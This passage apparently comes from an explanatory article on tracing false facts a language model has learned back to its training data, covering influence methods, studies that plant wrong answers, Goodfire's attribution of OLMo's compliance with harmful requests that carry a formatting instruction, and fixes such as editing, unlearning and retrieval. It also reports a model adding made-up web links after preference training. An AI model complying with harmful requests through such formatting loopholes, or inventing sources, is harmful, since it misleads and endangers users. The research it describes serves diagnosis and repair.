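Here g(document) is a list of numbers showing how the loss on the document changes with each weight, and g(answer) is the corresponding list for the model's answer. H, the Hessian, describes how these numbers change as the weights change. The simplest methods leave out H, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results.

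Suppose a model has only two weights and g(answer) is (2, 1). Three documents might then compare as follows.

| Document's gradient | Calculation | Effect of training on the document |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 | The answer becomes more likely |
| (−1, 2) | 2 × −1 + 1 × 2 = 0 | Almost no effect |
| (−1, −0.5) | 2 × −1 + 1 × −0.5 = −2.5 | The answer becomes less likely |

A training step of size 0.01 on the first document would lower the loss on the answer by about 0.025.

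Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a method of this kind, TrackStar, to an 8-billion-parameter model and its whole corpus of 160 billion tokens. TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding passages that stated a given fact, but better at finding passages that affected the model. The researchers measured this effect by training the model for one more step on each passage and checking how much more probable the fact became.

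Many of the influential passages didn't state the fact. Some only taught the model which names or answers were common. For the misprinted bridge, a search like this might return pages about other bridges from the 1910s along with the misprint. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained on more text.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked three influence methods against retraining. They trained small models on text from Wikipedia and from a collection called Common Corpus, then retrained them without the sentences that supported the facts they had learned. For facts that the retrained models no longer knew, a good influence method should have picked out the removed sentences. Among the ten sentences ranked highest for a fact, at best 35% in Common Corpus and 26% in Wikipedia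 mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France.

The experiment also gives some idea of how well deletion works. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of 3,221 facts. The retrained model missed 261 of these and still got about 60% right. Its total score was only 3.2 percentage points lower because it also got some facts right that the first model had missed.

The models may have learned the surviving facts from other sentences, or from supporting sentences that the filter missed. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the changes in both directions. A true fact has more indirect support than a misprint. Many pages suggest that Paris is in France without saying so, but few would suggest the wrong opening year for a bridge. Deleting a misprint should therefore work better than deleting these true facts did, although Sindlinger and colleagues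 didn't test falsehoods.

### Planted errors as a test

Tests of tracing methods are more relevant to learned falsehoods if researchers plant the falsehoods themselves. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) took groups of questions with the same answer, such as Italy, and changed half of the training answers in each group to the same wrong answer, such as Canada. One altered example gave Canada as the country that created caciocavallo, an Italian cheese. They did this for 20 pairs of answers and mixed in 3,000 unrelated facts.

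After fine-tuning on this data, Llama 3.1 8B gave the planted answer to 43.6% of new questions and the right answer to 37.2%. Without this training, the figures were 1.9% and 85.5%. The model had learned to swap the answers in general. For example, it said that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, although the training data didn't include that question.

Jiao and colleagues then used several methods to trace the false answers to their training examples. To check whether these examples had caused the errors, they removed the ten highest-ranked for each altered answer and retrained the model. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions to which it had always given the planted answer.

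| Tracing method | Share of supporting examples in the top 50 | Planted answers after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25) | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Similar activations | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Similar gradients (Grad Sim) | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| Another gradient method (LESS) | 49.1% | 23.0% |

Grad Sim did best here, but its 1.0% result may be unusually good. With two smaller models, 12.7% and 10.2% of the answers were still false after retraining. Jiao and colleagues also didn't report what happened when they removed ten examples at random. They had chosen questions that the model always got wrong, so retraining alone might have corrected some answers.

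The balance of the data could also explain why removing so few examples helped. The training set had roughly 60 false and 60 true examples for each altered answer. Removing ten false ones would leave the true answer in the majority, which might be enough to change the model's preference. If a corpus instead had 80 pages with a misprint and 20 correct pages, removing ten misprinted pages would still leave them outnumbering the correct ones 70 to 20.

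No method was best in every test. On an older benchmark, where the training sentences used much the same words as the questions, the text search method BM25 found 86.6% of the supporting examples for this model, while the best gradient method found 25.7%. A developer could reasonably begin with a text search, which takes little compute, and try gradients if the search finds nothing.

### Tracing a change through activations

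Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying the inside of AI models, has traced unwanted behaviour to OLMo's preference data. Each example contains a prompt and two replies, one marked as preferred. Training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined why OLMo 2 7B had started to comply with some harmful requests after this training. It refused the plain requests but often complied if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers traced the change as follows:

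1. They collected 150 requests that the model had refused before preference training but answered afterwards.
2. They ran both replies to each request through the earlier version of the model and averaged the activations for each reply. They then subtracted the refusal's average from the other reply's average.
3. They averaged these differences over all 150 requests to get a single direction in the space of activations.
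4. For each of the 378,000 training examples, they subtracted the rejected reply's activations from the preferred reply's in the same way.
5. They ranked the examples by how closely their differences matched the direction from step 3.

In the highest-ranked examples, the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. When the researchers removed the top 30,000 examples and repeated the preference training, harmful replies fell by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those examples instead reduced harmful replies by 78%, but slightly lowered performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the replies in the data, and leaving out replies from the four most problematic models reduced harmful replies by 84%.

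Ranking the data cost about $30 once the direction was ready, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for using a language model as a judge. But both alternatives did better when the researchers removed only a small number of examples. These results come from the method's developers and concern a broad behaviour. A developer could try the same method on a false date by comparing activations for "1913" and "1931", but Goodfire didn't test whether it can detect such a narrow difference.

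### Predicting what the model will learn

Goodfire also claims in *Predictive Data Debugging* that it can predict what preference training will teach a model before the training begins. It reports an R² of 0.9, meaning that its predictions account for 90% of the variation in the actual results.

The figure comes from *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped related features and measured how much more often each group appeared in preferred replies than in rejected ones. They used this difference to predict how training would change the model's replies, then trained the model and measured how often the same groups appeared in its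 replies before and after.

The R² of 0.9 therefore measures how well they predicted changes in groups of features on prompts from the same dataset. It doesn't mean they could predict 90% of the false claims a model would learn. When they predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, R² was only 0.58. This lower figure is more relevant to a learned falsehood, which usually concerns one narrow subject.

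One of the changes they found does involve false information. After preference training, the model included more web links in its replies to questions on sensitive topics, and a manual check found that almost all of these links were made up. Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to stop training from rewarding an unwanted feature. One of them subtracts a penalty:

new reward = original reward − λ × strength of the feature

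Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Goodfire reports that its methods made the invented links less common but didn't return them to their earlier level. A penalty on links could make a model use fewer of them, but wouldn't teach the model which web addresses exist.

Goodfire is building these methods into a product, so independent tests would be valuable. Outsiders can run them because Ai2 publishes the preference data, the training instructions and copies of the model from intermediate stages. Leon Bergen of Goodfire says this let the team change one part of the process and compare the result with Ai2's official models (Ai2, 2026).

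Outsiders can show that a model consistently gives a false answer, but if its training data is secret, they can't search the corpus or retrain the model without a suspect document. This is why researchers could only infer where GPT-3 had learned "vegetative electron microscopy".

### Correcting the data and retraining

Once developers have found the source of an error, they can correct or delete it. Correction is usually better because it gives the model the right answer to learn, whereas deletion may leave it without one. Consistent with this, Goodfire found that swapping the replies reduced the unwanted behaviour more than removing them did.

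Ai2 chose deletion in the OLMo case. Ai2's wider corpus probably contains conversations in which other chatbots give their own cutoff dates, so a model without examples of the right date might repeat one of those. Ai2 didn't report how OLMo 2 32B answered questions about its cutoff date afterwards. Adding the correct date to the training examples or to the chat template would have fixed the problem more completely.

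Correcting the original claim may also leave claims that depend on it in the training data. If some pages describe the bridge's centenary celebrations in 2013, the model could still infer that it opened in 1913. A developer would need to search the data for mentions of the bridge's age, its anniversaries and comparisons with other bridges.

The main disadvantage of retraining is its cost. Developers can repeat post-training fairly cheaply, as Goodfire did, but few would repeat pretraining to correct one wrong date. They will usually have to wait until they train the next model to correct an error from the pretraining corpus.

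### Training on corrections

Developers can also fine-tune the finished model on the right answer. This is fast and usually works for direct questions, but some of Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models still failed at the guessing game, which required them to use the fact. Corrections should therefore include examples that use the date, such as calculating the bridge's age in 1950.

Training a model on thousands of corrections could damage its other knowledge, because the corrections are facts it hasn't yet learned. Training on new facts caused such damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. Kaplan and colleagues' penalty for changing the model's other predictions should limit the damage.

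Models can also forget corrections. Ai2 describes a study in which researchers inserted new facts into the pretraining of OLMo models about every 100 steps. The models' confidence in a fact rose each time they trained on it, then gradually fell. They forgot facts repeated word for word faster than facts that were paraphrased. A developer who plans further training should therefore word each correction in several ways and include some of the corrections in the later data.

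### Editing and unlearning

Editing programs change selected weights directly instead of running ordinary training. In a simplified account, a layer multiplies a list of numbers for the bridge's name, k, by a table of weights, W, to produce a list of numbers that represents 1913. To make it produce v, the list for 1931, a program can calculate

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

The new table gives exactly v for the bridge. For another name, with the list m, the output changes by

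(v − Wk) × (k · m) / (k · k)

If the last part is 0.05, the other name receives 5% of the change, so thousands of edits could cause the kind of interference that Kaplan and colleagues found in fine-tuning.

Editing is quick and needs no corpus, but it may change little beyond the model's direct answer. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, models mostly failed to use an edited fact in related tasks. Those edits replaced true facts with false ones. Restoring a true fact that agrees with the rest of what the model has learned might be easier, but a developer should check whether the edited model still describes the bridge as older than the First World War.

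Unlearning makes a model less likely to repeat a false claim, but does not necessarily teach it the correct one. The simplest version reverses the usual training step to raise the loss on the false statement. Suppose the model gives the false year, 1913, a probability of 80%, the correct year, 1931, a probability of 10%, and all other years a combined 10%. If unlearning removes 1913 and leaves the others in proportion, 1931 rises to only 50%, so half of the model's answers are still wrong.

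Sun and colleagues removed recently learned claims with little harm to the main task, but their method might also erase rare true facts. Unlearning a false date may not remove related claims, such as the year of the event's centenary, if the model has stored them separately.

### Supplying the right fact in the prompt

With retrieval, the software looks up the bridge in a reliable database and adds the correct year to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. It can do this for a new error within minutes, and the developer can easily undo it.

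In Slocum and colleagues' tests, detailed search results could correct a planted falsehood, but they could also lead a model to accept a false claim, so this repair depends on the source being accurate. A model can also work out the bridge's age correctly if the prompt includes the right year.

The repair works only if the software detects that a prompt requires the fact. A question about the bridge's opening would trigger a database search, but a request for a list of structures built before 1914 might not. The model could then include the bridge because its weights still hold the wrong year. Retrieval is therefore most useful as a quick repair while the developer corrects the data for the next model.

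### Checks before training

Developers can find some errors earlier by extracting factual statements from the corpus and comparing them with a knowledge base, a database of facts that people have already checked. Even an accurate program would produce many false alarms, because most statements are true. Suppose that 1% of a million statements are false, and that the program catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the true ones:

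false statements flagged: 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000

true statements flagged: 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800

More than two-thirds of the flagged statements are true, so deleting them all would remove more correct information than errors. A knowledge base also tends to cover well-known facts, which probably have plenty of correct pages in the corpus, and is least likely to include the obscure bridge. If the misprint entered both the knowledge base and the corpus from the same reference work, the two would match and the check would miss the error.

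Another precaution is to prepare a set of questions with verified answers, keep it out of the training data and test the model on it at each stage. If a fault has spoiled 1% of the relevant facts, the chance that a random set of 300 questions includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Such a test could expose a bug that converts thousands of weights wrongly, but it would almost certainly miss a single misprint. The test's answers must come from a separate source, since answers taken from the damaged data would contain the same mistake.

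Developers can also train two small models, one with a new batch of data and one without it, and compare their answers. This can catch an error that neither a database nor a list of questions covers, if someone examines the answers that changed. The models may also differ by chance, so developers should repeat the comparison with different random seeds. A small model may not learn an error that a larger one would, so finding no errors doesn't prove the data is safe.

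### Why keyword filters remove corrections

The simplest precaution is to delete every page that contains a known false phrase, but this can make the falsehood more common relative to the truth, because pages that correct an error usually repeat it. Suppose that 500 pages make a false claim, 400 of them in the same stock phrase, and that another 100 pages explain why the claim is wrong, 95 of them quoting the phrase. The filter leaves 100 false pages and 5 corrections, so the ratio of false pages to corrections rises from 5 to 1 to 20 to 1.

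| Pages | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Make the false claim | 500 | 100 |
| Correct it | 100 | 5 |
| Share that make the false claim | 83% | 95% |

The filter has removed most of the false pages but also nearly all of the corrections. The model would train on fewer copies of the claim and almost nothing that contradicts them. Even if the filter caught every false page, the model might not learn how to respond to a user who brings up the claim.

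Tracing methods can make a similar mistake by flagging refusals of unsafe requests as unsafe. Jiao and colleagues tested whether they could find unsafe training examples among harmless ones, then repeated the test after adding examples in which the assistant refused similar unsafe requests. A score of 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score of the method based on similar activations fell from 0.989 to 0.585, because it often flagged the refusals. The score of WildGuard, a model trained specifically to recognise unsafe content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

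Those tests were about safety, but a filter for false claims has the same problem, because a page that makes a claim and a page that corrects it share most of their words. To keep the corrections, the filter has to detect whether a page supports or rejects the claim.
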